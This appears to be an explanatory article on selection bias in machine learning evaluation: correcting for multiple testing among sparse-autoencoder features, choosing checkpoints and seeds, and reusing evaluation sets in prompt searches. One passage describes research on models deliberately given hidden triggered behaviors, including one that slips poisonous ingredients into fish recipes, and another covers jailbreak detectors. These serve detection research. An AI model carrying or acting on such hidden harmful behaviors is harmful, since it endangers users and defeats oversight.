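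A permutation test adjusts for the correlations between features. The researcher shuffles the labels, recalculates every feature's score, records the highest and repeats this many times. The top feature on the real labels is significant only if its score beats nearly all of the recorded ones. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses this test for SAE features. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) searched 1,089 locations in a language model for information about demographic identity. It used a permutation test, citing the winner's curse, and also sample splitting, which is still needed because a permutation test doesn't reduce the top feature's inflated score.

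Researchers exploring an SAE often want a list of promising features and can tolerate a few false positives. They can control the *false discovery rate* (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the features they keep. If 400 of the 32,000 features pass the 0.001 test, about 32 of them probably passed by luck, or 8% of the list. If only 40 pass, luck probably accounts for about 80%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this calculation for every possible threshold and picks the most lenient one that keeps the estimated share below a chosen level, such as 10%. The 10% applies to the list as a whole, so it may not hold for the few features that researchers then pick out because they find them most compelling.

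### Knockoffs

Testing features one at a time has another weakness. SAE features often fire together, so a feature with no information of its own can pass because it accompanies one that does. The knockoff method tests all the features together and asks whether each one beats a fake copy of itself. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used it to look for features related to sentiment in film reviews:

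1. Record the activations of an SAE on 4,096 sentences labelled positive or negative. The SAE came from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and had 32,768 features. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active.
2. Generate a fake copy of each feature. The copies are random numbers with the same correlations among themselves, and with the other real features, as the originals have. The computer generates them without seeing the labels, so they add no information about sentiment.
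3. Train one classifier on all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero.
4. For each feature, calculate W, the size of the real feature's weight minus the size of its copy's weight.
5. Keep every feature with W of at least t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

A useless feature is no more likely to help the classifier than its copy is, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with a W far below zero therefore estimates how many useless ones are equally far above it. Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. For the formula to hold, at most 11 features can have had a W of −0.158 or lower.

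The method guarantees a 10% false discovery rate only if the copies imitate the real features' distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, but SAE features are typically zero on most inputs and positive on a few. One of the highest-ranked features fired on only 5% of the sentences, whereas a copy drawn from a normal distribution is almost never exactly zero. Because of this mismatch, a useless feature may no longer have an even chance of scoring higher than its copy, so the 10% is better read as a target.

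Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not, but the test does not fully support this. A feature can fail because its signal is weak or because another feature carries the same information, and 98% of the SAE's features were never tested. Filtering by activity did not use the labels, so it should not have favoured false positives, but it may have removed rarely active features that matter.

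Two of the supporting figures reuse the data that was used for selection or training, which is the problem the method was meant to solve. The average W of the kept features was 5.4 times the average absolute value of W among the rejected ones, and the paper treats a ratio above 2 or 3 as meaningful. But the features were selected by W, and keeping the top quarter of pure noise from a normal distribution would already give a ratio of 2. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the sentences it was trained on.

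The study also used a single random seed, and another set of copies might have led to a different list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds can recover substantially different features, so even the candidates can change.

### The dead salmon

In a well-known demonstration of multiple testing, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009), researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. Out of 8,064 voxels, 16 responded significantly at the 0.001 level. Chance alone would produce about eight, and smoothing the images, as they did, makes false positives cluster. When they corrected for multiple comparisons,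 no voxels remained significant, even at a threshold of 0.25.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model, using random weights. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activation patterns correlated with the reviews' sentiment at the 0.05 level, and a probe could predict sentiment better than chance. According to the paper, this is the easy case, and a standard correction should remove the correlations.

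A probe's success on a random network can survive correction for selection because it may not be luck. Random weights scramble a sentence but keep some of its information, so a probe may still be able to detect words like "awful". The probe would also work on new sentences, but its success would not be evidence of anything the network learned in training.

The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with randomized versions of itself. If B random networks go through the same analysis, the p-value is

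p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but in a test with 100 random networks and 1,000 sentences, none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. The test may have missed a small difference, since the later layers showed a clear upward trend. By the same test, probes for parts of speech did beat those on random networks in BERT's middle layers, and probes for the locations of places did so in the last layers of another model.

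SAEs can score little better than random baselines. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs trained on random networks could get interpretability scores surprisingly close to those for trained networks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) fixed either the SAE's feature directions or its activation patterns at random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 when used in probes, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. Selection may partly explain why the scores were so close, because among thousands of random directions, a few will line up with almost any concept. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) makes a similar comparison for features that predict errors on multiple-choice questions. One selection method reached an average AUROC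 of 0.775 on test data, compared with 0.761 for randomly chosen features.

According to *The Dead Salmons*, a deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. For example, a network might copy its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and output 1 if either node is 1. Explanations that mention only A, only B, or both all predict every output correctly. Neither more data nor a correction for multiple comparisons can decide between them, because none of the three fits by luck. But setting A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the explanation that mentions only B. Doing the same to B rules out the one that mentions only A.

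The argument shows that corrections for multiple comparisons are not enough, but they are still worth making. Without one, the researcher with 32,000 useless features has 32 false leads to investigate.

### When a real difference is the wrong one

Ma and colleagues tested what their "reasoning features" were responding to. They found the words that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text that contained no reasoning. This made 45% to 90% of the features fire more, depending on the setting. They examined 248 of the remaining features using a language model, which wrote texts without reasoning that activated each feature and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. They judged none of the 248 to be a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down".

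New examples of reasoning would contain the same phrases, so these features would also have passed a test on held-out data. Ma and colleagues' tests were strict. They classified each feature by the strongest result from several ways of inserting words, which can itself create a winner's curse, and they gave the language model up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. A feature that tracked reasoning well but imperfectly could have failed. Still, inserted words alone had a large effect on between 23 and 66 of the top 100 features, which is too many for luck to explain.

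### What happens when someone changes the feature

Researchers often select a feature by correlation and then use it to change the model's behavior, either by amplifying it ("steering") or by setting it to zero ("ablation"). *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example of how this can fail. In it, two activations are always equal, but the model's output depends only on the second. The first correlates perfectly with the output, yet changing it alone has no effect.

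Running a model on ordinary text shows how it responds to the combinations of activations that the text produces, but steering usually creates other combinations. Guo and colleagues prove that when it does, and without further assumptions about the model, scores based only on ordinary activations and outputs are compatible with a steering effect of any size in either direction.

They tested the practical consequences on four language models, using one layer of each and tasks such as naming a country's capital. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others. Their main selection method corrected for multiple testing within each task, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Even so, the estimated effect of steering a feature was typically only 3% to 5% of what a probe's weight implied.

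For ablation, the probes predicted the right direction of change in only 17% to 35% of the cases where the output changed. The rate is below 50% partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as a miss, and a probe that read only the last token predicted no change for features that fired elsewhere. Predictions from the model's gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each activation would affect the output, were right 91% to 97% of the time.

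The difference also affected which features looked best. Guo and colleagues chose up to ten features per task on training prompts and ablated them on held-out prompts. For every model and task, the sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights. In three of the four models, the gradient sets also had larger effects than those chosen by the method that used Benjamini–Hochberg. The researchers planned this comparison before running it, but after seeing their overall results. The comparison also favors gradients because they directly estimate the effect of an edit. Gradients became unreliable when the researchers steered features at five times their highest observed activation.

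The top-ranked features may not be the best set for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) replaced half of the top features with random picks from slightly lower in the ranking, and some of these mixed sets steered the model better than the original set. However, choosing the best of several random sets is also a form of selection, so its score may be inflated too.

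### A test with three separate splits

A large effect does not show what a feature means. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether features affect the specific concept researchers would assign to them. It split 1,200 Wikipedia passages, using 60% to train the SAEs, 20% to select features and 20% to judge them. It did this for two layers in each of two Pythia models.

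The selection test measured enrichment, which is how many times more often a particular token comes next when the feature fires than in general. A feature passed if its enrichment was above 4. The test rejected all 16 null controls, which included random directions and features that almost never fired. The researchers acknowledge that these controls were too easy to reject. One type was a noisy copy of a real feature, but the noise had reduced its enrichment from at least 137 to about 1.

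They then took the 150 most enriched features from each of the four settings and ablated them on the final 20% of passages. A feature counted as supported if removing it hurt predictions of its own token significantly more than predictions elsewhere. Of the 405 features they could test, 45% were supported, compared with 0.5% of control features that fired about as often and as strongly. Enrichment was therefore useful evidence, but more than half of the enriched features they tested failed.

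Some of those failures may be due to the test. The researchers checked it on directions designed to affect the chosen token. It detected 90% of them in the smaller model but only 7% in one layer of the larger model. In the smaller model alone, the test supported 40% of the selected features and none of the controls. A second test, which activated features where they were normally inactive, supported 65%, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. The researchers also revised the analysis several times after seeing a first set of results, although the first version had given a similar figure of 46%.

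With separate splits, the researchers could not test 191 of the 600 selected features, mostly because the token never appeared in the final part of the data. For 118 of these, the token was the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in the selection data, all in one article. An earlier version of the ranking had favoured tokens that occurred as few as three times, because a ratio based on a rare event can become very large by chance.

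### Why a causal test needs fresh examples

Checking a feature's correlation on fresh examples can show that it was selected by luck. But if those examples also contain the word "wait", the check can't show that the feature responds to that word instead of reasoning. A causal test can address both problems if the researcher first states what should and shouldn't change. For example, removing a feature for "wait" should make that word less likely without damaging reasoning that doesn't use it.

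Causal effects still have to be measured on examples that weren't used to choose the features. A researcher who ablates 100 features and reports the largest effect has selected a winner again, this time by causal score. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a physics paper, follows a sensible order. It ranks features on one set of examples, retests them on another and compares them with matched controls. Only the features that pass go on to intervention tests.

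A network may use a feature even if ablating it has no effect. In the network with two nodes, removing A alone changes nothing, because B still carries the same information.

### Explanations written from a feature's strongest examples

Researchers usually work out what a feature means by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Often a language model reads these texts and writes a short description of the feature. Using the strongest examples is another form of selection. They may differ from the other texts that activate the feature, so a description that fits all of them can still be wrong.

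*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of mistaken feature descriptions. According to an existing description, one feature responded to web development instructions, but texts written to match that description did not activate it. The feature was specific to the programming language Dart. Another feature supposedly detected third-person singular verbs, but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both descriptions would have looked plausible beside the examples they were based on.

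Researchers often check a feature's description by giving it to another language model and asking that model to predict which held-out texts activate the feature. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) used this check to compare descriptions based on ordinary text with descriptions based on artificial texts designed to activate a feature strongly. The model recognised 71% of the held-out texts that activated the feature when the description was based on ordinary text, but only 38% when it was based on artificial texts. The extreme examples had apparently made the descriptions too narrow.

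AI agents doing interpretability research make the same mistake. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), agents searched for features that matched a given concept, using test sentences they had written themselves. Features that looked promising on those sentences often did worse on the benchmark's held-out texts. One agent's feature for Portuguese missed several of the eight held-out Portuguese passages.

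Held-out texts are a better test if they include near misses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, rates a label as weakly supported if its only evidence is selected activating examples. It recommends testing the label's predictions on unseen texts with and without the concept, then on counterexamples that separate the feature from similar ones. For the Dart feature, these would include code in other programming languages. A description that passes these tests may still explain only when the feature fires. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* warns that a label based on top examples need not describe what happens when someone changes the feature, so claims about that effect need a separate intervention test.

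## Choosing the best checkpoint or training run

Researchers have far fewer checkpoints than SAE features to choose from, and the checkpoints are much more alike. Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller dataset) often produces ten or more saved checkpoints. Researchers may also repeat the run with several random seeds, which fix chance details such as the order of the training examples, and with different hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. With three seeds, five learning rates and ten checkpoints per run, there are 150 candidates.

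If all 150 checkpoints were equally good and the errors in their scores were independent, the multiplier κ would be about 2.6. But training changes a model gradually, so neighbouring checkpoints answer most questions the same way and most of the error in their scores is shared. If the ten checkpoints of each run had exactly the same errors, only 15 distinct candidates would remain, and κ would be about 1.7. The actual κ is between these two values. Runs with different seeds share the test questions but not the training history, so their errors are less correlated than those of neighbouring checkpoints.

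In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared a small Qwen model with later versions of itself, using a sampling method that lets two models share an answer as often as their probabilities allow. After ten steps of reinforcement learning, 60% to 80% of the distinct answers cancelled out of the comparison with the original model. After 250 steps, when the models had diverged further, only about 6% did. In a related test with ordinary independent sampling, almost none cancelled. Two nearly identical checkpoints can therefore get quite different scores if their answers are sampled independently.

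### Choosing on half of the test questions

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of checkpoint inflation. It covers 75 fine-tuning runs on maths and commonsense questions, using models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The runs span 24 combinations of model, task and training settings, most with three seeds. Each run produced 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints, and every checkpoint answered the test questions without random sampling. In a typical run, the best and worst checkpoints were 3.5 percentage points apart, which makes choosing among them look worthwhile.

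For each run, they did the following:

1. Split the test questions at random into two halves.
2. Find the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half.
3. Compare that checkpoint with the run's last checkpoint, on both halves.
4. Swap the halves, then repeat everything for 200 random splits and average the results.

On the half of the data used to choose it, the best checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points. On the other half, it won by 0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.34. The difference, calculated before rounding, is 1.29 points, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.59. Each half was used once for choosing and once for scoring, so the last checkpoint's score cancels out of this difference. The 1.29 points therefore measure how much luck in the selection inflated the best checkpoint's score, and they account for almost all of its apparent lead.

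On the full set of test questions, the best checkpoint beat the last by 0.97 points, close to the 0.96 expected if the leading checkpoints are nearly equal. In that case, doubling the number of questions should divide the inflation by √2, from 1.29 to 0.91, and the real gain adds 0.05.

The inflation is also smaller than independent errors would produce. Each half of the main maths test had about 660 questions. With that many questions, eleven equally good checkpoints with a true accuracy of, say, 70% and independent errors would inflate the best score by 2.8 points. A correlation of about 0.8 between the checkpoints' errors would reduce that to 1.3 points. This estimate is rough, because the 1.29-point figure is an average over tests of different sizes and real differences between checkpoints also reduce inflation.

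Chang and colleagues also tried a selection rule that doesn't use the correct answers. It finds the most common answer to each question among the run's checkpoints, then picks the checkpoint that agrees with those answers most often. The inflation was smaller, at 0.31 points, but its interval excluded zero. The most common answer is often the right one, so a checkpoint that agrees with it unusually often on a particular set of questions tends to have been lucky on them.

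### Comparing the choice with the last checkpoint

Choosing a checkpoint on separate validation data removes the inflation, but the chosen checkpoint may be no better than the last one. In 60 of the maths runs, Chang and colleagues picked checkpoints by their accuracy on about 300 validation questions, then scored them on the test questions. The chosen checkpoints beat the last ones by an average of 0.01 points (interval −0.33 to 0.35). The gain was positive in nine of the 19 combinations of model and settings and negative in the other ten.

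With 32 validation questions, the chosen checkpoints were 0.31 points worse than the last ones, although the interval for this difference also includes zero. Using about 300 questions instead of 32 improved the chosen checkpoints by 0.32 points, which apparently made them about as good as the last ones.

A common alternative is to pick the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which measures how improbable the reference answers are under the model. This did 0.70 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint. A researcher who compared only the two selection rules would find that selecting by accuracy did 0.71 points better than selecting by loss, and might present it as a successful way to choose checkpoints. In these runs, however, selecting by accuracy did almost no better than keeping the last checkpoint.

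The maths comparisons reanalysed existing runs, so Chang and colleagues trained 12 new models on commonsense questions, with the analysis fixed in advance. They used 1,024 questions for validation and 4,000 for testing. Choosing a checkpoint by accuracy beat using the last one by 0.09 points, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22. They call the gain unresolved, which is fair because the intervals for both groups of runs allow a small benefit. But those intervals make an average gain of even half a point unlikely in either group.

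The result may depend on how the runs ended. Chang and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily throughout training, so the last few checkpoints probably differed little and were unlikely to go wrong. Choosing is easier when the candidates differ more. Zhang, Yue and colleagues compared checkpoints from steps 10, 50 and 250, choosing on 64 prompts and testing on 64 others. The chosen checkpoint was also the best on the test prompts in 71 of 72 comparisons, but these reused three training runs, so they are far from independent.

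### When the last checkpoint is a poor choice

Choosing an earlier checkpoint can bring a large real gain, as in adversarial training, where an image classifier is trained on pictures altered to fool it. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter found that accuracy on altered test images peaked partway through training and then fell substantially. Stopping near the peak matched the gains of almost all the newer methods they examined.

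Using test images to find the best checkpoint makes them a selection set. Rice, Wong and Kolter recognised this and chose the checkpoint again using a validation set taken from the training images. This recovered nearly all of the benefit, which showed that most of the gap between the best and last checkpoints was real. Many later papers on adversarial training report both checkpoints, so readers can see how much depends on the choice, but some still pick the best one on test images. On CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with 10,000 test images, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, so the inflation should be small compared with a drop of several points. It could still matter when two methods differ by half a point.

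Early stopping raised a different problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. During training, some strong models began to copy the weak models' mistakes, and stopping when accuracy on the true labels peaked improved the results. Burns and colleagues said this was not a valid method, since human supervisors would not have the true labels. They treated the improvement as a sign that copying the weak models' mistakes was lowering the strong models' accuracy, and that discouraging the copying might help.

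Fresh test questions would not solve this problem. If a researcher used one set of true labels to decide when to stop training and another to score the model, the score would be accurate, but nobody could follow that procedure in the situation the experiment represents.

### Two safety studies that found little inflation

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested ways of detecting jailbreak prompts. One detector was a small language model with 12 checkpoints from its final phase of training. They write in the main text that they chose the checkpoint using only validation data, but in an appendix they call the original choice "test-driven" and examine whether it mattered.

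The appendix compares the checkpoint that did best on validation data with the one that did best on the test data. The measure is F1, which combines precision and recall into a score between 0 and 1. The gap in test F1 was 0.001 or less on the three jailbreak tests, 0.004 for hate speech, 0.008 for personal information and 0.019 for toxic language.

The checkpoint that the paper used was neither of these on the main jailbreak test. It had the best average over all the tasks, but on each of the three jailbreak tests it scored slightly below the checkpoint that validation data would have chosen (0.960 instead of 0.962 on the main test). Whatever data Majhi and colleagues used to choose it, their choice did not make the jailbreak results look better than choosing on validation data would have.

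There was little inflation to find. The main test had 5,924 prompts, which gives the F1 score a standard error of about 0.0025. Even picking the best of 12 equally good checkpoints with independent errors would inflate the score by only 0.004. In another jailbreak test, 97% of the prompts were malicious, so a detector that flagged everything would score 0.985, almost exactly what the best checkpoints scored. The 0.019 for toxic language may not be luck, because selection on validation data gave the same late checkpoint for every task, and the paper reports that later training eroded the model's ability to recognise toxic language.

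The second study reports no inflation, but its check is less convincing. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), Kutsyk and Zieliński took models with known hidden behaviors, such as switching to French after a trigger word, and trained an add-on that makes each model describe its own behavior. They gave each model 100 prompts and collected five answers to each. They counted a prompt as a hit if at least one answer described the behavior correctly.

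Each add-on had eight checkpoints. To choose one, Kutsyk and Zieliński split the 100 prompts in half 200 times, each time finding the checkpoint that did best on one half and recording its hit rate on the other. They chose the checkpoint that won most often and reported its hit rate on all 100 prompts. The held-out hit rate was within 0.003 of the reported one for every behavior, and they concluded that selection had not inflated the scores.

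That agreement is good evidence if they chose a new checkpoint for each split and scored it on the held-out half. If they scored the reported checkpoint every time, the agreement is automatic, because the average over many random halves of 100 prompts is close to the average over all 100, however lucky the checkpoint was. The second case seems more likely, because they used one answer per prompt during selection and had to score a rival checkpoint separately to get its five-answer hit rate. Winning most of the random splits is also almost the same as having the highest score on the full set, so the procedure resembles ordinary selection on the test prompts.

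For the model that had learned to slip poisonous ingredients into fish recipes, they reported an earlier checkpoint than the one that would usually have won, because it described the behavior in more general terms. The usual winner scored 99% on all 100 prompts, within a point of the one they reported. Scores that close to 100% leave little room for inflation, but scores for their other behaviors leave more. A test like Chang and colleagues' would settle whether selection inflated the scores, by choosing a checkpoint on one half of the prompts and comparing its hit rate on the two halves, with the same number of answers per prompt.

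Kutsyk and Zieliński handled another choice more safely. When they picked checkpoints for the models with broadly harmful hidden behaviors, they took those that showed the behavior most strongly, without looking at the self-reports. The poisoning model gave harmful answers to 8.8% of prompts with a marine theme and 2.9% of other prompts. That 5.9-point difference is probably a little too high, because it was the largest among the saved checkpoints. But luck on those prompts does not affect the self-report scores, which come from other prompts and measure something else.

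In all three studies, the candidates were few and closely related, and the plausible inflation was at most a few points, but the claimed effects differed in size. Majhi and colleagues found that a small classifier beat a much larger model by 26 points of F1 on disguised jailbreaks. Kutsyk and Zieliński's hit rate averaged 66%, compared with 39% for the earlier method. Even seven points of inflation, roughly the most that eight equally good checkpoints could produce on 100 prompts, would leave most of that 27-point lead intact. In Chang and colleagues' runs, the question was whether choosing a checkpoint gained about a point, and the inflation was as large as the effect.

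### Reporting the best seed

Choosing the best of several seeds can add a second error that fresh test questions don't remove. Suppose a researcher trains five models that differ only in their seeds. The true accuracies of such models have a standard deviation of one point, and so does the part of the measurement error that they don't share. By the formula given earlier, the best of the five will score about 1.6 points above the average seed. Half of that lead is selection inflation and would vanish on new questions. The other half would remain, because the chosen model is more accurate than the average seed.

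Whether the real half of the 1.6-point advantage belongs in the report depends on whether the claim is about one model or a training method. A developer who deploys that particular model wants to know how well it performs, so the real advantage counts, and a score on fresh questions is the right number. But most papers make claims about a training method. Someone who applies the method with a new seed should expect the average result, so the whole 1.6 points is an overstatement.

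Using four times as many test questions cuts the inflation from 0.8 points to about 0.3. But the best seed's real advantage rises from 0.8 points to 1.0, because the researcher gets better at picking the luckiest training run. The researcher can find out how much of the result came from the seed only by training more models.

Choosing a checkpoint usually misleads less, because the choice can be part of the method. If the instructions are to save ten checkpoints and keep the one with the best validation score, anyone can follow them and expect a similar result on fresh questions. A researcher can also make choosing the seed part of the method by training five models and keeping the one that scores best on validation data. The researcher should then count the compute used for all five runs and give competing methods five runs as well.

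A single lucky run can have much the same effect even if nobody selected it. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to understand implied meanings. Their main results come from one run, but they also report the average of three. The table shows accuracy in percent on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before training | Main run | Mean of three runs | Human estimate |
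|---|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega | 81.7 | 85.8 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| Ludwig | 82.7 | 86.5 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| MetoQA | 71.8 | 80.3 | 79.8 | 80.0 |

The main run is slightly above the human estimate on two of the three benchmarks, but the three-run mean is below it on all three. The average improvement over the original model changes much less, from 5.5 points for the main run to 4.9 for the three-run mean.

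Smaller leads are less reliable. Park and colleagues tested whether it helps to train the model to consider what a speaker could have said instead. On Ludwig, the main run beat a version trained without this by 2.2 points, but the mean of three runs beat it by only 0.7. The other version's score comes from a single run, which may also have been lucky or unlucky. The three Ludwig scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. With that spread, reporting the best of five runs would add about 1.5 points on average, twice the 0.7-point lead.

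## Reusing one evaluation set over many rounds

Picking the best of five seeds is a single choice, but many searches go in rounds. The researcher tests some candidates, writes new ones based on those that scored best, and tests the new ones on the same items. Statisticians call this *adaptive* reuse because later candidates depend on earlier scores.

Counting only the candidates in the final comparison understates the size of such a search. If a researcher writes four prompts per round for 20 rounds, only four compete with the current best at the end, but any of the 80 could have scored well by luck. With equally good candidates, κ is 1.03 for four and about 2.4 for 80. A developer who privately tries many versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishes only the best one also hides the size of the search.

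Even the full count can be too low, because an adaptive search can combine the luck of many candidates. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how this could happen in a machine learning competition. An entrant submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, discards those that score below chance, and answers each question by a majority vote of the rest. Each remaining set is slightly better than chance on these questions, and voting combines their slight advantages. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 questions, the vote would score about 61%, compared with about 52.6% for the best single submission, but it would get 50% on new questions. Xu and colleagues' leaderboard correction does not cover this kind of search, because it assumes a fixed pool of models.

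Ordinary data analysis can produce the same result. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out examples was over 63%, though no classifier could truly do better than 50%. The accuracy was inflated because the held-out examples had also been used to select the attributes.

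### A lucky incumbent

Suppose a search scores every candidate on the same items, keeps the recorded scores, and replaces its current best candidate, the *incumbent*, only when another scores higher. The incumbent's score can then never fall. A prompt that scored 37% on the first 100 requests keeps that score in every later round, even if its true success rate is 30%.

The inflated score also makes the incumbent harder to replace. A new prompt with a true success rate of 34% needs at least 38 successes on the same 100 requests to beat the incumbent's score of 37%. This happens about 23% of the time if the new prompt's errors are independent of the incumbent's. If the incumbent had scored its true rate of 30%, the new prompt would win about 77% of the time. When the new prompt does beat 37%, its own score is about six points too high on average, so the reported result remains inflated.

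Hu and Tang call this possible effect "lock-in". It is weaker if the new prompt is a close rewrite that succeeds on the same lucky requests. It can help a search in which most new candidates are worse than the incumbent, because the incumbent's inflated score keeps them out. In one exploratory comparison, Hu and Tang drew 64 new questions every round instead of reusing the same 64. The search adopted twice as many changes, but the real gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4. The comparison had only three runs of each kind, and the runs with new questions also produced fewer valid candidates per round.

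### Twenty rounds of self-improvement

Hu and Tang's main study followed whole searches, and they fixed its design and hypotheses before the first run. As in their work described earlier, a Qwen model rewrote its own instruction, and the best of four new versions replaced the current one if it scored higher, a rule called greedy acceptance. Each run started with a one-sentence instruction and lasted 20 rounds. In each round, the model saw four of its mistakes from a separate pool of questions, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring.

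They repeated this eight times in each of four settings, with 16, 64 or 256 selection questions, and scored the results on 600 held-out questions. In the table, "gap" is the final selection-set score minus held-out accuracy, and "real gain" is the held-out improvement over the starting instruction, both in percentage points.

| Task and model size (billions of parameters) | Gap, 16 questions | Gap, 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
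|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type, 1.5 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| Sorting questions by type, 7 | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Sorting bank messages, 1.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| School maths, 1.5 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

In the runs with 16 questions on the bank messages, the selection score rose by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy ended slightly below where it started. Someone watching only the selection score would have mistakenly concluded that accuracy was steadily improving. The gap between the two scores shrank when the number of questions increased from 16 to 256. This drop was statistically significant in the other three settings and narrowly missed significance here.

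Some of the gap existed before any selection, because 16 questions can suit the starting instruction by chance. After subtracting each run's initial gap, the average inflation was 13.6 points with 16 questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. With 16 questions, more than half of this inflation built up within the first three rounds.

Later adoptions added less inflation than Hu and Tang's formula for fresh questions predicts. With 16 questions, replacing an incumbent that the search had selected overstated the gain by 5.2 points on average, compared with a predicted 9.7. Lock-in would produce this pattern, since each new candidate is compared with an incumbent whose score was already raised by luck, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

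A one-sentence instruction leaves plenty of room for improvement. Hu and Tang also had a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, start from a competent instruction, which is closer to what happens late in a research project. With 16 questions, the measured gains were 14.8 points on the question-sorting task and 11.7 on the bank-message task, but the real changes were −1.5 and 0.2. With 256 questions, the measured gains were 6.0 and 3.6, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0. These are averages over eight runs, four of which Hu and Tang added after seeing the first results.

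### An honest report and a better search

A search can find a good candidate and still report too high a score for it. For example, GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically, keeps a pool of candidate instructions and adds new ones after examining failures. It scores every candidate in the pool on the same validation questions and outputs the top scorer.

Hu and Tang ran GEPA with 16 validation questions and a budget of 1,000 evaluations. On the question-sorting task, the validation score improved by 38.8 points, of which 19.2 were real. On bank messages, it improved by 18.8 points, of which 1.2 were real. On school maths, it improved by 6.2 points, but the returned program was 0.9 points worse than the original. These are the scores GEPA uses for selection. The original GEPA paper reports accuracy on separate test sets, so the experiment does not show that the paper's published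 gains are inflated.

With 256 validation questions, the measured gains were within about three points of the real ones. But the real gain on question sorting was 18.9 points, almost the same as with 16 questions, so the larger set made the measurements more accurate without improving the search.

One possible reason is that scoring each candidate on more questions leaves less budget for finding candidates. After 1,000 evaluations, GEPA had found only three candidates with 256 questions. Hu and Tang therefore extended the budget to 2,250 evaluations, by which point GEPA had nine candidates with 256 questions and 91 with 16. The real gains on question sorting were still nearly equal, at 19.0 and 18.5 points, while the measured gain with 16 questions was 45.0 points.

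Larger selection sets did improve the search in some other cases. In the pre-registered runs, they helped on question sorting (see the table) but gave no detectable benefit on school maths. MIPROv2, another prompt optimizer, chooses from a fixed list of proposed instructions. Its real gain on question sorting was 11.4 points when it selected on 256 questions and 5.8 when it selected on 16.

Hu and Tang tested a stricter rule for adopting changes, *select-then-confirm*, which picks the best candidate on one half of the selection set and adopts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. With 16 questions, select-then-confirm adopted 31 changes across the four settings, five of which lowered held-out accuracy. Greedy acceptance adopted 69, of which 19 lowered it. But select-then-confirm also rejected useful changes. Its final instructions scored 1.6 points lower on average than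 those from greedy acceptance, with a standard error of 1.2, so the experiment gives no evidence that the stricter rule improves the search as a whole.

The method's final selection scores still overstated held-out accuracy by 10 to 18 points. It reused the same two halves of the data in every round, so the half meant for confirmation had also become part of the selection set.

Another rule used pilot runs to estimate how much of each measured gain was real. When Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh questions, this rule beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision. Over whole runs with reused questions, it finished 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a standard error of 1.1. On question sorting, a conventional significance test scored 7.4 and 12.3 points below greedy acceptance because it rarely adopted anything.

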